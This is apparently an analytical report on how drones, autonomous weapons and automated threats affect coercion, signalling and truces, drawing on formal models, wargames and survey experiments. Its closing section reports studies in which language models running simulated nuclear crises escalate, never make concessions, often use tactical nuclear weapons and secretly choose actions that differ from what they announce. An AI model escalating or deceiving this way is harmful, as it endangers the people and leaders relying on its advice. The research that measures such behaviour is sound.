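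A side that launches a limited strike tries to show both resolve and restraint, for instance by destroying one missile launcher and leaving the rest of the battery alone. If it sends pilots, the risk to them shows that it cares about the issue. If it sends a drone, the choice of target can still show restraint, but the attack shows much less about what that side would sacrifice.

Drones may also make it harder for a target to believe that complying will keep it safe. J. Wesley Hutto and Kelly Grieco concluded that armed drones are poor tools of coercion in counterterrorism, because the constant surveillance and low-risk strikes that make them effective also complicate "assurances of restraint", according to the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021). One plausible reason is that a group on the ground can't tell whether a drone is checking its compliance or preparing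 to attack.

### Cheap force and staying power

A common argument is that a government that risks only machines shows less resolve than one that risks soldiers. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, accept this for some conflicts and reject it for others. They reason that to signal resolve, a government must make a sacrifice in proportion to the war it is threatening to fight.

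If a state threatens a target that is too weak to hit back, it would lose little in a war fought with autonomous weapons. The target then has no reason to doubt the threat, and moving some drones to the border may be enough of a signal. But if the target can devastate the threatening state's cities, war would still be terrible for that state however cheap its drones were, so sending them doesn't show that it is willing to accept the damage. Sterbenz and Trager's extreme example of the second case is a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

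In conflicts of this second kind, they expect states to keep using tripwire forces, which are small units stationed where an attack would almost certainly kill them and put their government under heavy pressure to enter the war. As machines take over more of the fighting, a willingness to risk lives should become a stronger signal because fewer situations require it. This gives leaders a reason to keep soldiers in danger even when machines could replace them.

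Strong states also lose some ways to signal resolve to weak opponents. Private demands are often persuasive because making them carries risks, such as provoking the other side to seek allies. An overwhelmingly powerful state faces little such risk. Sterbenz and Trager expect such states to rely more on their reputation for carrying out threats, which gives both sides a reason to fight over issues they might otherwise concede.

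The political scientist Amy Zegart (2014) challenged the idea that the costliest signals are the most credible, and suggested that low-cost signals from armed drones might coerce more effectively than "boots on the ground". Between 2015 and 2017, she surveyed 259 foreign military officers attending classes at the US National Defense University and Naval War College. The survey found costly signals less credible than theorists had assumed, according to Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*. Her explanation is that long, inconclusive wars test a country's ability to continue more than its willingness to start. A country that can keep striking for years at little cost can credibly threaten to do so.

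By this argument, if B's main hope is that A will tire of the fighting, A's cheap drones could remove that hope and lead B to negotiate. But Zegart limited the claim to states with armed drones facing opponents without them, and was writing about advanced combat drones then in development. In Ukraine and Sudan both sides have drones, so each can credibly threaten to continue and neither has much reason to give in first. The survey recorded officers' opinions about threats, and their governments might act differently under bombardment.

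There is little historical evidence on whether threats become less convincing when force costs less to use. In *Cheap Threats*, Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that the United States made its threats less convincing when it reduced the cost of using force through drones, contractors and precision weapons. She found that 55% of American threats meant to change an opponent's behaviour succeeded during the Cold War, compared with 25% afterwards. In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser points out that this comparison rests on 19 cases, 11 from the Cold War and 8 from later. Counting three doubtful Cold War successes as failures lowers the rate for that period to 27%.

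Sechser found no evidence that a rumoured American nuclear threat to China in 1953, which supposedly secured the Korean armistice, ever reached Chinese officials. After the bombing of Hanoi and Haiphong in December 1972, North Vietnam signed a ceasefire almost identical to one it had accepted three months earlier.

Sechser also asks why anyone would doubt a threat that is cheap to carry out. In his view, the United States struggles because the kind of force it needs to impose its will, a long ground war, is still expensive. During the 2011 intervention in Libya, President Obama publicly ruled out sending American ground troops, so Muammar Gaddafi knew how far the United States would go.

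Sechser's and Zegart's arguments are more compatible than they first appear. Drones can support a credible threat to keep bombing, but they add little to a threat to invade and occupy. Drones should therefore help a side that wants a modest concession more than one that wants its enemy to surrender.

### Shooting down a machine

A second body of evidence concerns how states react when they lose a machine. For *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran seven games with 28 participants who had military experience. Each team of three to five acted as a US planning cell during a crisis between two fictional countries, Katunia and the US ally Dakastan. Katunia shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. Four teams lost a Predator drone. The other three lost a crewed MC-12, and all four people on board died. The scenario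 was otherwise identical.

All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended a military strike, and none of the four drone teams did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were the three with crewed aircraft. Seven games are still very few, and Lin-Greenberg relied on the discussions as much as the count.

Players who lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team concluded. But they also feared that doing nothing would encourage more attacks, so they proposed protests, sanctions, fighter escorts or a show of force. Teams that lost a crewed aircraft looked for limited strikes. One debated whether to move forces into position first, hit a single missile site or destroy a whole company of them. It chose to attack one site from friendly airspace.

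Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose a response on a five-step scale from no action to a limited airstrike. They preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the aircraft's pilot had been rescued. So the absence of deaths does not explain the whole difference.

*Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* reported a 2016 survey experiment by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which American experts and members of the public were more willing to escalate over a crewed aircraft than over a drone. Indian respondents were "far more balanced", according to Schulman's *Weird Birds* (2018), so it is unclear how far the American pattern applies outside the United States.

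The best-known real case occurred on 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large US Navy surveillance drone. Relations were already tense because President Trump had withdrawn from the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. The drone had cost $130 million, but the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the incident could have started a wider war if the aircraft had not been a drone. Trump gave much the same explanation, saying "We had nobody in the drone" and adding that a crew would have made a big difference.

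Because no Americans had died, Trump could let the loss pass without having to explain why he hadn't retaliated for their deaths. We can't tell from a single case whether this was decisive, because he may have had other reasons to avoid a war. Lin-Greenberg compares two shootdowns from 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

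This suggests that losing a drone during peace talks is less likely to wreck them than losing a crew. But if attacking drones seems safe, both sides may do it more often. Lin-Greenberg found some support for this in a separate wargame and warned that repeated losses could eventually provoke a stronger response, especially from a state with few drones.

### Policy, setting or fault

An enemy can learn about a government's intentions from a signal only if the government chose to send it. When an autonomous weapon fires or holds fire, the enemy has to judge whether leaders ordered it to, whether it followed a setting somebody chose months earlier for another reason, or whether it malfunctioned.

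Military forces acted without their leaders' approval long before autonomous weapons existed. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without permission from Moscow. President Kennedy said that if the Cubans or Soviets fired on more planes, the United States should bomb the missile sites. The unauthorized shootdown nearly led to an American attack on Soviet forces.

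When human officers control a weapon, a government can ask who gave the order to fire, but an autonomous weapon may fire without anyone having decided on that particular shot. Two automated forces could clash without either side intending it. Sterbenz and Trager compare this to the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs reacting to each other caused a sudden collapse in US share prices. They add that machines might prevent some wars, because they make fewer of the errors that humans make and do not suffer from stress in a crisis.

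Doubt about who is responsible weakens peaceful signals too. Suppose B thinks there is a 25% chance that A wants to settle. If A wants to settle, it orders a week's pause half the time, and otherwise it never does. If every pause is ordered, one quiet week convinces B that A wants to settle. Now suppose a fault or a routine setting also keeps A's drones on the ground in 20% of the weeks when A has ordered nothing. A will then be quiet in 60% of weeks if it wants to settle and in 20% if it does not, so one quiet week raises B's estimate only from 25% to 50%.

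When it is unclear whether an automated attack was ordered, a leader who wants to avoid retaliating can treat it as a malfunction. But a leader who ordered the attack can also call it a malfunction, and one who did not order a pause can take credit for it. If the malfunction excuse is plausible, a promise to hold fire binds a government less, because the government faces weaker consequences for breaking it.

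Announcing an act in advance helps show that it is deliberate. If A says that its drones will stop striking railways for three days from six in the morning, and they do, a coincidental fault is an unlikely explanation. A complicated pattern is more convincing than a halt to all strikes, because few faults would produce it. A strike on the second day would still leave B unsure whether A had lied or lost control, and an AI system advising B's leaders would face the same uncertainty.

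### Signalling rules announced in advance

Sawada and colleagues model a more ambitious kind of announcement, in which a state publicly commits to a rule for how it will signal before it knows how resolved it will be in a future crisis. The rule might require expensive exercises if the state turns out to care greatly about the territory. When the crisis comes, the state learns how much it cares, and the rule determines its signal. The challenger sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If it attacks, the state is still free to fight or give in.

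Such a rule greatly reduces what a state must give up to send a signal. In the earlier example, a resolved defender had to give up 32 because an unresolved one would have copied anything less. Under a binding rule, the unresolved defender can't copy the signal, so it only has to be visible. The state can then use the available signal that requires giving up the least, which is 10 in this example.

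The rule can also reverse what a signal means. Suppose the defender has an 80% chance of being resolved. Without a rule, it expects to spend 80% of 32, or 25.6. With a rule that makes it spend 10 if resolved, it expects to spend 8. If the rule instead makes it spend 10 when unresolved, doing nothing shows resolve, and it expects to spend only 2. In the model, the defender does best by assigning the costly signal to the less likely type.

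Both versions of the rule carry the same risk of war as ordinary sunk-cost signals. War breaks out only when a resolved defender meets a challenger that would attack anyway. In the example, 60% of challengers would, so if half of defenders are resolved, the probability of war is 30%. Tying hands still gives a better average result for a state that can impose a large enough penalty on itself for backing down. Sawada and colleagues therefore recommend their rule for states that can't, and for those states the rule also makes war less likely.

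Researchers have suggested two ways for a state to bind itself to a rule for signaling resolve. It could pass a law that prescribes certain actions, or build an automated system that assesses its resolve and carries out the signal, perhaps by using up ammunition without hurting anyone. The US DEFCON system already provides some of the groundwork by linking threat levels to planned changes in military readiness. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that the high alert was quickly using up spare parts, but also that the Soviet Union would immediately notice any reduction in readiness. Standing down can therefore also be a signal.

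The model is about threats, but a similar rule could in principle work for peace offers. A government might commit to stop attacking the enemy's power grid for three days whenever it becomes willing to accept a compromise. If the rule were binding, a short pause would be enough to prove the government's sincerity without it having to make itself vulnerable.

Timing is a serious obstacle because a state has to commit before it knows its intentions, and by the time a government thinks about peace offers, it usually knows whether it wants peace. The rule would be easier to adopt before a war or, in a long war, before an election or a change of leader. Someone must also give the law or the algorithm accurate information. A government planning a new offensive could tell its system that it was ready to compromise, and the enemy would have no easy way to check.

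Even a binding rule might not be honest. In the deterrence model, the state gains most by always revealing its type, but this depends on an assumption about how its expected payoff changes with the challenger's beliefs, and that assumption may not hold for peace offers. Suppose there is a 30% chance that A will be sincere, and B will answer a pause with its own if it is at least 60% sure that A is sincere. Under an honest rule, A would pause only when sincere, so B would pause 30% of the time. If A's rule also ordered a pause in two out of every seven insincere cases, B would see a pause half the time and would still be 60% sure that A was sincere. An A that benefits from B's pause whatever its own intentions would choose the less honest rule, and B would respond to the pause even knowing this.

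Faults make the smallest signals risky. Sawada and colleagues assume that the challenger sees the signal clearly, but on a battlefield B could easily miss a very small signal or mistake a fault for one. The reversed rule is especially vulnerable because a broken radio or a grounded fleet also does nothing. A peace offer would probably need a longer and more distinctive pause than is optimal in the model, which would lose some of the advantage of a small signal.

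A government could avoid having to vouch for its own intentions by basing the rule for its drones on something both sides can see. It might announce that the drones will stay behind a certain line as long as the enemy keeps its artillery out of range. The enemy would no longer need to guess what the government privately wanted, but it would have to believe that the government would not change the rule after the artillery was withdrawn.

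## Promises not to resume the war, and automated threats

A government that wants peace today may have no way to prove it will still want peace next year, when its army may be stronger. Automation may make this commitment problem worse, because factories and software updates can quickly change the balance between two drone forces during a truce. Automation may also ease the problem if a government can let a machine it cannot overrule carry out its threats or promises.

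### How a shift in power can rule out a truce

Powell shows that a large and rapid shift in power can make peace impossible. Suppose, for example, that A and B are at war over a province that yields benefits worth 1 every year. Both sides value next year's benefits at 90% of this year's (a discount factor, d, of 0.9), so a permanent income of 1 a year is worth 1 ÷ (1 − d) = 10. Fighting to the finish would permanently destroy a share w of the province's value, here 20%, and the winner would get the rest. A's chance of winning, p, is 60% today. If A agrees to a truce, B will rearm, and from next year A's chance will be only q.

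Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8 to A. To persuade A to stop, B can let it have the whole province this year, which is worth 1. But B cannot credibly promise to give A more in later years than A could then win by fighting, because B will be stronger and have no reason to keep such a promise. If q is 40%, fighting next year would be worth 0.4 × 0.8 × 10 = 3.2 to A, or 2.88 after discounting. The best truce available is therefore worth 3.88 to A, less than 4.8, so A fights on. If q is 55%, the best truce is worth 4.96, so A can accept it.

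In symbols, A fights if p(1 − w) ÷ (1 − d) is greater than 1 + d × q(1 − w) ÷ (1 − d), which simplifies to (1 − w)(p − d × q) > 1 − d. In this example, the right side is 0.1, and the left side is 0.192 if q is 40% and 0.084 if q is 55%. A truce becomes impossible once q drops below about 53%, so an expected loss of only about seven percentage points is enough to keep A fighting.

The speed of the shift matters too. If A's chance of winning fell from 60% to 40% at five points a year, the left side would never rise above 0.084. B could compensate A each year for that year's small loss of power, and the truce could hold, even though the same shift would have prevented it if it had come all at once.

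This calculation assumes that once B is stronger, it keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. Under Powell's own condition, which is less pessimistic, B can promise A everything except what B could win in a war. If q is 40%, B could win 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the province's original value by fighting, so A could keep up to 52%, compared with 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% under the harsher assumption. A accepts the truce at 52%, and under Powell's condition it fights only if it expects q to fall below about 28%.

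The right assumption depends on whether A, once weaker, would go back to war rather than accept worse terms. If B expects A to give in, B will push A down toward 32%.

Making war less destructive makes the problem worse, especially under Powell's condition. If machines cut the destruction from 20% to 5%, A fights whenever it expects q to fall below about 50%, compared with 28% before. This is because B compensates A for its loss of power out of what peace saves from destruction, and those savings are now smaller.

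The calculation explains why A keeps fighting, but not why a war like this would stop short of victory. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) similarly thought that commitment theories of war did not yet explain how fighting ends. One possible answer is that the fighting removes the cause of the expected shift. If A destroys the factories that would have made B stronger, for example, it no longer has to fear what B will do with a truce.

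### Rearming during a truce

During a war, B uses up drones at the front and A bombs the factories that make them. A truce stops both, so B's stock may grow much faster than during the fighting. Suppose A has 6,000 drones and B has 4,000, and that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total. This crude assumption gives A the 60% chance in the example. If A builds 1,000 drones a month during the truce and B builds 2,000, after ten months A has 16,000 and B has 24,000. A's chance has fallen to 40%, which is enough to rule out a truce under the harsher assumption.

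A software update could change the balance faster, because B could install it in days. If new guidance software makes each of B's original 4,000 drones twice as effective, they are worth 8,000 of the old ones, and A's chance falls from 60% to 43%.

A could keep fighting without being sure that any of this will happen. Suppose it thinks B may be working on an upgrade that would cut A's chance of winning to 40%, and that otherwise the balance will stay as it is. Under the harsher assumption, A keeps fighting if it puts the probability of the upgrade above about 36%. B may have no upgrade and may want peace, but it would have difficulty proving this without letting A inspect its weapon software.

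The Korean armistice of 1953 allowed each side to replace worn-out aircraft, armoured vehicles and other weapons only one for one, with weapons of the same type and effectiveness. In 1957 the United Nations Command announced that it would no longer follow the rule, and accused the other side of having already broken it. Inspectors could recognise a new type of jet by sight, but a drone's effectiveness depends much more on its software, so two drones that look identical may differ greatly in what they can do.

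Rearmament doesn't always shift power, since A can also build and upgrade, and each side may soon copy the other's improvements. But if B expects to lose its lead within a few months, it has a reason to attack before A catches up. A series of temporary leads could therefore repeatedly put a truce at risk, with a different side tempted to attack each time.

Powell adds that a state may prefer war even if the balance never changes, because continuing to deter the enemy costs so much. Suppose a truce gives A 60% of the province, but A has to spend 15% of the province's value every year to guard its share. That leaves A with 45%, while war gives it an average of 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. If victory would end the need for guards, A does better by fighting. Cheap drones could help by making a border less expensive to defend, unless both sides have to keep replacing them to match each other's upgrades.

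### Threats that leaders cannot withdraw

A government can discourage its enemy from breaking a truce by threatening to return to war. But if the enemy breaks the truce in a small way, the government may decide that war isn't worth it. In the report's first example, war was worth 45 to A and 30 to B. Suppose they agree to split the province 60–40, and B then seizes a village worth 2. A still has 58, much more than the 45 it would get from war, so it will probably let B keep the village. B knows this, so it may take another.

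If a machine will certainly restart the war after any seizure, B must choose between 40 and 30, so it leaves the village alone. Automation could also help with the shift in power described above. If B believes that A's forces will automatically resume the war when B demands better terms, it has less reason to push A from 52% down to 32%. A truce that would otherwise fail could then hold, unless the shift is so large that B would do better by fighting anyway.

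The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic version of this argument. Two drivers race toward each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car wins, because the other driver can see that no one else can prevent a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, apply the idea to nuclear weapons. A leader may not carry out a threatened nuclear attack, because the enemy could retaliate in kind. A computer doesn't take that risk into account unless somebody has programmed it to. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that people would still have to design the system and turn it on, and might be able to override it.

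### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) described the system based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. US officials confirmed key details.

In a crisis, the Soviet general staff would send a radio station part of the code that unlocks nuclear missiles, allowing the station to act without further orders. If its instruments detected nuclear explosions nearby and a break in communication with the general staff, it would assemble a launch order and transmit it through a buried antenna to sites up to 600 miles away. Rockets at those sites would launch automatically, fly over the country's missile fields for 30 minutes and radio the order directly to the missiles, without any decision by local crews. The Soviets tested the system on 13 November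 1984, when one of these rockets relayed an order to a long-range missile, which then launched itself toward a test area in Kamchatka.

Accounts differ on how much Perimeter left to people. According to Blair, a small team at the radio station carried out certain mechanical procedures, and everything else was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz write that the system instead transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, drawing on the journalist Nicholas Thompson's reporting, also describes a single man with a launch button. If these later descriptions are right, Perimeter was mainly a way to pass the decision down the chain of command. The United States did something similar without an automated system. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear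 retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

Perimeter is also a poor example of Schelling's argument, because the Soviets kept it secret. A driver gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel if the other driver doesn't see it. For *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), Thompson interviewed Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel, about the system. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), Thompson writes that the Soviets were habitually secretive and feared that the United States would disable the system if it found out. Thompson thinks the most interesting reason for the secrecy was that they had also built the system "to deter themselves". Leaders who are confident that their forces can retaliate after their deaths have less reason to launch on a warning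 that may be false. By this account, Perimeter's designers wanted to give leaders more time to decide, not to take the decision away as Schelling's driver does.

### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

Since no government has openly used an automated nuclear threat to coerce another, Schwartz and Horowitz tested such threats in survey experiments in Britain. The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Respondents first read that President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, without mentioning nuclear weapons. They then read a version in which he explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one variant Putin would make the final decision to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically when Russia's early-warning systems detected the attack.

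The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public, about half of whom read each variant. On average, those who read about the automated threat put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line 12.3 percentage points higher than those told that Putin would decide. They were also more reluctant for NATO to cross it, with 20% strongly opposed, compared with 10.9% of the other group.

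The wording may have exaggerated the difference, because Schwartz and Horowitz told respondents outright that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. They removed that sentence for a second study of about 1,060 people in February 2024. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

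The third study surveyed 117 members of the British Parliament in October 2024. Each MP read both variants, in random order. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both cases, so automation did not make the threat more credible to them, but their support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was in control, or may have thought that backing down from an automated threat would be easier to explain to voters.

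Mentioning nuclear weapons had a more consistent effect than automating the threat. In the first study, 35% of respondents thought nuclear use was likely after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Explicit threats also made the public more willing to raise military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons, so a state that makes such threats may face a better-armed opponent later.

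These results modestly support the idea that automation strengthens a threat. They are weaker evidence about truces, partly because respondents read that British and US intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real enemy might doubt that the machine existed, or suspect that a general could switch it off. The threat was also nuclear, and the MPs were making choices about a fictional war. A conventional system guarding a ceasefire line would threaten less damage, and its owner might have to use it repeatedly.

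### Why a threat needs an assurance

Schelling also pointed out that a threat works only if the target can avoid the punishment. "One more step and I shoot" has to imply "And if you stop I won't," because someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop.

Suppose A demands that B pull back from a town worth 10 points to B, and threatens an attack that would do B 30 points of harm. B should comply only if this reduces its chance of being attacked by more than about 33 percentage points. If B expects an attack with 60% probability if it refuses and 10% if it complies, the difference is 50 percentage points, so it should pull back. Now suppose A automates the attack. The probability rises to 90% if B refuses, but also to 60% if it complies, because the system is hard to stop and may not detect that B has left. The difference is now only 30 percentage points, so the threat no longer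 gives B enough reason to pull back, even though an attack is more likely if it refuses.

Schwartz and Horowitz found signs of this trade-off. In their first study, automation raised the public's estimate of the chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line, and of mistaken use by more than 13 points if NATO did not. By the arithmetic above, respondents had no more reason to comply than before. Yet they became more opposed to crossing the line, perhaps because they were responding to the overall danger instead of comparing the two risks. The MPs saw no significant increase in the risk of an accident.

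Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that powerful states often fail to coerce weaker ones because their promises of restraint are unconvincing. Saddam Hussein, for example, had little reason to meet American demands in 2002 and 2003 if he expected the United States to overthrow him anyway. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme only after repeated assurances that the United States would not seek to remove him. In 2011, the United States joined a military intervention against his government.

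To test the argument, they surveyed 1,028 Americans in March 2018 about a fictional crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. Some respondents read that China had the stronger forces in the region, and others read that the United States did. Each respondent also read either that China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam for five years or that it had pressed Vietnam for further concessions.

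Military superiority made China's threat 0.40 points more credible on a five-point scale, but made its assurance 0.18 points less credible. A record of keeping its agreement with Vietnam made the assurance 0.34 points more credible, had no significant effect on the threat's credibility, and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. Military superiority also made respondents less willing to resist overall, so the gain in the threat's credibility outweighed the loss in the assurance's credibility in this case.

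*Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* finds in a formal model that threats are widely useful, but assurances are necessary only if war would break out without them. A side deciding whether to accept a truce is often in that position, because it is already at war and may lose ground or soldiers if it stops first.

An automated threat can include an assurance. A could program its drones to strike B's artillery only while the artillery is firing, so that B can stop the attacks by ceasing fire. This might be more believable than a promise from angry commanders. But if A's leaders can change the program, they can also change the terms after B has complied, and B has little more than their word to rely on. If they can't change it, a fault or a badly written rule could keep the attacks going when both governments want them to stop. An automated threat is therefore most useful when both sides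 can see exactly what triggers and ends it. The program must also be hard to rewrite but easy to suspend if it goes wrong.

### Programs that can read each other

Computer science offers a way for two sides to make promises that depend on each other. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Suppose each side must program its drones for a single night. If both hold fire, each gets 3 points, and if both attack, each gets 1. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the enemy does, a side gets one more point by attacking than by holding fire, so both attack and get 1.

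Now suppose that each program can read the other before it acts. Both sides submit a program that holds fire if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. The programs match, so both hold fire and each side gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program attacks and B gets at most 1. Neither side can gain by changing only its own program, even though they play only once and no court enforces the deal.

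Tennenholtz proves a more general result for any number of players. Programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others worked together against it. In principle, this could solve the commitment problem between A and B. If programs could bind both sides forever to a 60–40 split of the province, the agreement would be worth 6 to A and 4 to B, more than the 4.8 and 3.2 they would get from fighting now. A would also no longer need to worry about B's growing strength.

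The rule is fragile, however. If the two sides' programmers write it slightly differently, the programs don't match and both attack. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes a program that holds fire with some small probability and otherwise does whatever the opponent's program would do against it. The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study this approach in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* and note that it treats programs that act alike the same, even if their code differs.

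Enemies face bigger obstacles than mismatched code. Tennenholtz assumes that both programs are open to inspection, but an army that reveals how its drones choose targets helps its enemy deceive them. He also assumes that the players carry out whatever their programs select, but a government could submit a peaceful program for comparison and load a different one into its drones, or leave the drones alone and attack with artillery. In his model each side submits its program once, whereas a truce lasts for months or years and either army can install a new version at any time. If B can replace its program after rearming, A still has the same reason to keep fighting.

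The original result also assumes that the players know the payoffs, but enemies usually don't know how much the other side values the territory or how long it can keep fighting. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends the idea to private information, using programs that reveal what a player knows only if certain conditions are met. That might allow a side to disclose a weakness only to an opponent whose program would not exploit it. Each side would still need to check that the disclosed information is true and that the other is actually running the program it claims to run.

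The result is more useful for machines that both sides have agreed to expose, such as a small set of sensors and guns along a ceasefire line. Even there, applying it can prevent only attacks by those machines.

### Showing restraint after a shift in power

The stronger side can also try to make its own promise believable. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a case in which rivals of the United States may attack first because they fear it will develop AI powerful enough to threaten their survival. This is Powell's problem on a much larger scale. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince these rivals that it would not use such an advantage.

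Governments can show resolve by making sacrifices, but this may not work for showing peaceful intent. Suppose the United States gives up something valuable as a sign of peace. An aggressive American government would make the same sacrifice if this prevented an attack while it developed its AI, and it would have more to gain, since it could dominate its rivals afterwards. The government that makes the promise may also be replaced before it has to keep it, and a leader who is restrained today may behave differently with overwhelming power. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if their own country benefits.

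Patell and Guest think it is more promising for a state to risk losing something later if it breaks its word. For example, it might keep AI chips in another country and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them. The difficulty is making the loss large enough. Suppose A and B agree to split the province 60–40, and B then becomes strong enough to push A down to 32%. B would gain 28% of the province's benefits every year, worth a total of 2.8 years' benefits from the whole province. B would have to deposit something worth about that much with a neutral holder that could stop B from taking it back by force.

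They also discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and AI systems that refuse to help threaten another country. Either could remove the temptation to break a promise, but rivals would have to believe that the restrictions worked and that there were no secret systems without them. Patell and Guest note that developers still can't make AI systems refuse reliably. At a front line, an active shield would also have to distinguish an attack from a flare, a stray shot or return fire provoked by its own side.

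These proposals concern countries at peace, which have embassies, trade and perhaps years to build trust. Enemies at war are less likely to agree on a neutral holder, and each may regard the other's past promises as worthless. They may also be unwilling to reveal weapons they expect to need again within weeks.

But restraint can be useful even when rivals aren't certain of it. Patell and Guest argue that if rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether the United States would use it, a moderate increase in confidence may be enough to prevent an attack. In the software example, A kept fighting only if it put the chance of a major upgrade above 36%. If B could lower A's estimate from 50% to 30%, for example by limiting test flights or allowing inspectors into some of its factories, A would do better to accept the truce, even without proof that no upgrade existed.

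## What AI models do when they can end a simulated war

A leader deciding whether to fight on or accept terms could ask an AI model for advice. Since 2024, researchers have had language models run or advise simulated countries and recorded what they chose. Most of these studies test whether models start or widen wars. In some, the models also have ways to stop, but they rarely use them. The reason could be a trait of the models, the way a game rewards victory, or a list of actions that contains no workable settlement.

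### The first wargames

In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, each of eight copies of a model ran a country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to starting a war. All five models tested escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a game, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025). GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human feedback, escalated most. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and nuclear attacks were rare, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

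The same year, Lamparth and colleagues ran a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. They found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts and gave different answers when the scenario changed, according to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026).

### Nuclear crises without a settlement

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing nuclear-armed states in a crisis that could last up to 40 turns. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the enemy's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

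The menu had 30 actions. Eight were concessions or withdrawals, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender, and one of these was to cease military activity and propose a ceasefire. Another action returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. The remaining 21 ran from a diplomatic protest to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents pushed its already extreme choices further up the scale.

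Payne suggests two explanations for the missing concessions. Training may have left the models able to escalate but not to give in, or they may act as if any concession would ruin their reputation. The rules of the game also gave them little reason to concede. On each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that proposed a ceasefire while its enemy attacked would lose ground. Even if both sides had proposed a ceasefire on the same turn, the game would have continued, because only conquest, surrender, mutual destruction or the turn limit could end it.

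The scenarios also discouraged conceding. In one, three allies had said they would reconsider their security commitments if the leader backed down. In another, a declining power learned that retreat would set off challenges around the world. A human player who took these briefings at face value might have refused to concede too.

Some of the pattern may still come from the models. Reducing patrols would have meant losing barely more territory than returning to the pre-crisis line, yet no model ever did it. The models were given a description of each action but not its numerical value, so they had no information about how small the difference was. Payne counts the return of all forces to their pre-crisis positions as the status quo, but an army that has advanced would regard it as a much bigger concession than fewer patrols. If we count it as a concession, the models conceded 45 times. A version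 of the game in which two ceasefire proposals stop the fighting would show how much of the result depends on the rules.

The models behaved differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the scenario about allies, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side used a nuclear weapon, although one was slowly losing territory. When Claude played itself in a different scenario, both sides escalated quickly and the game ended in seven turns.

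### Deadlines

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

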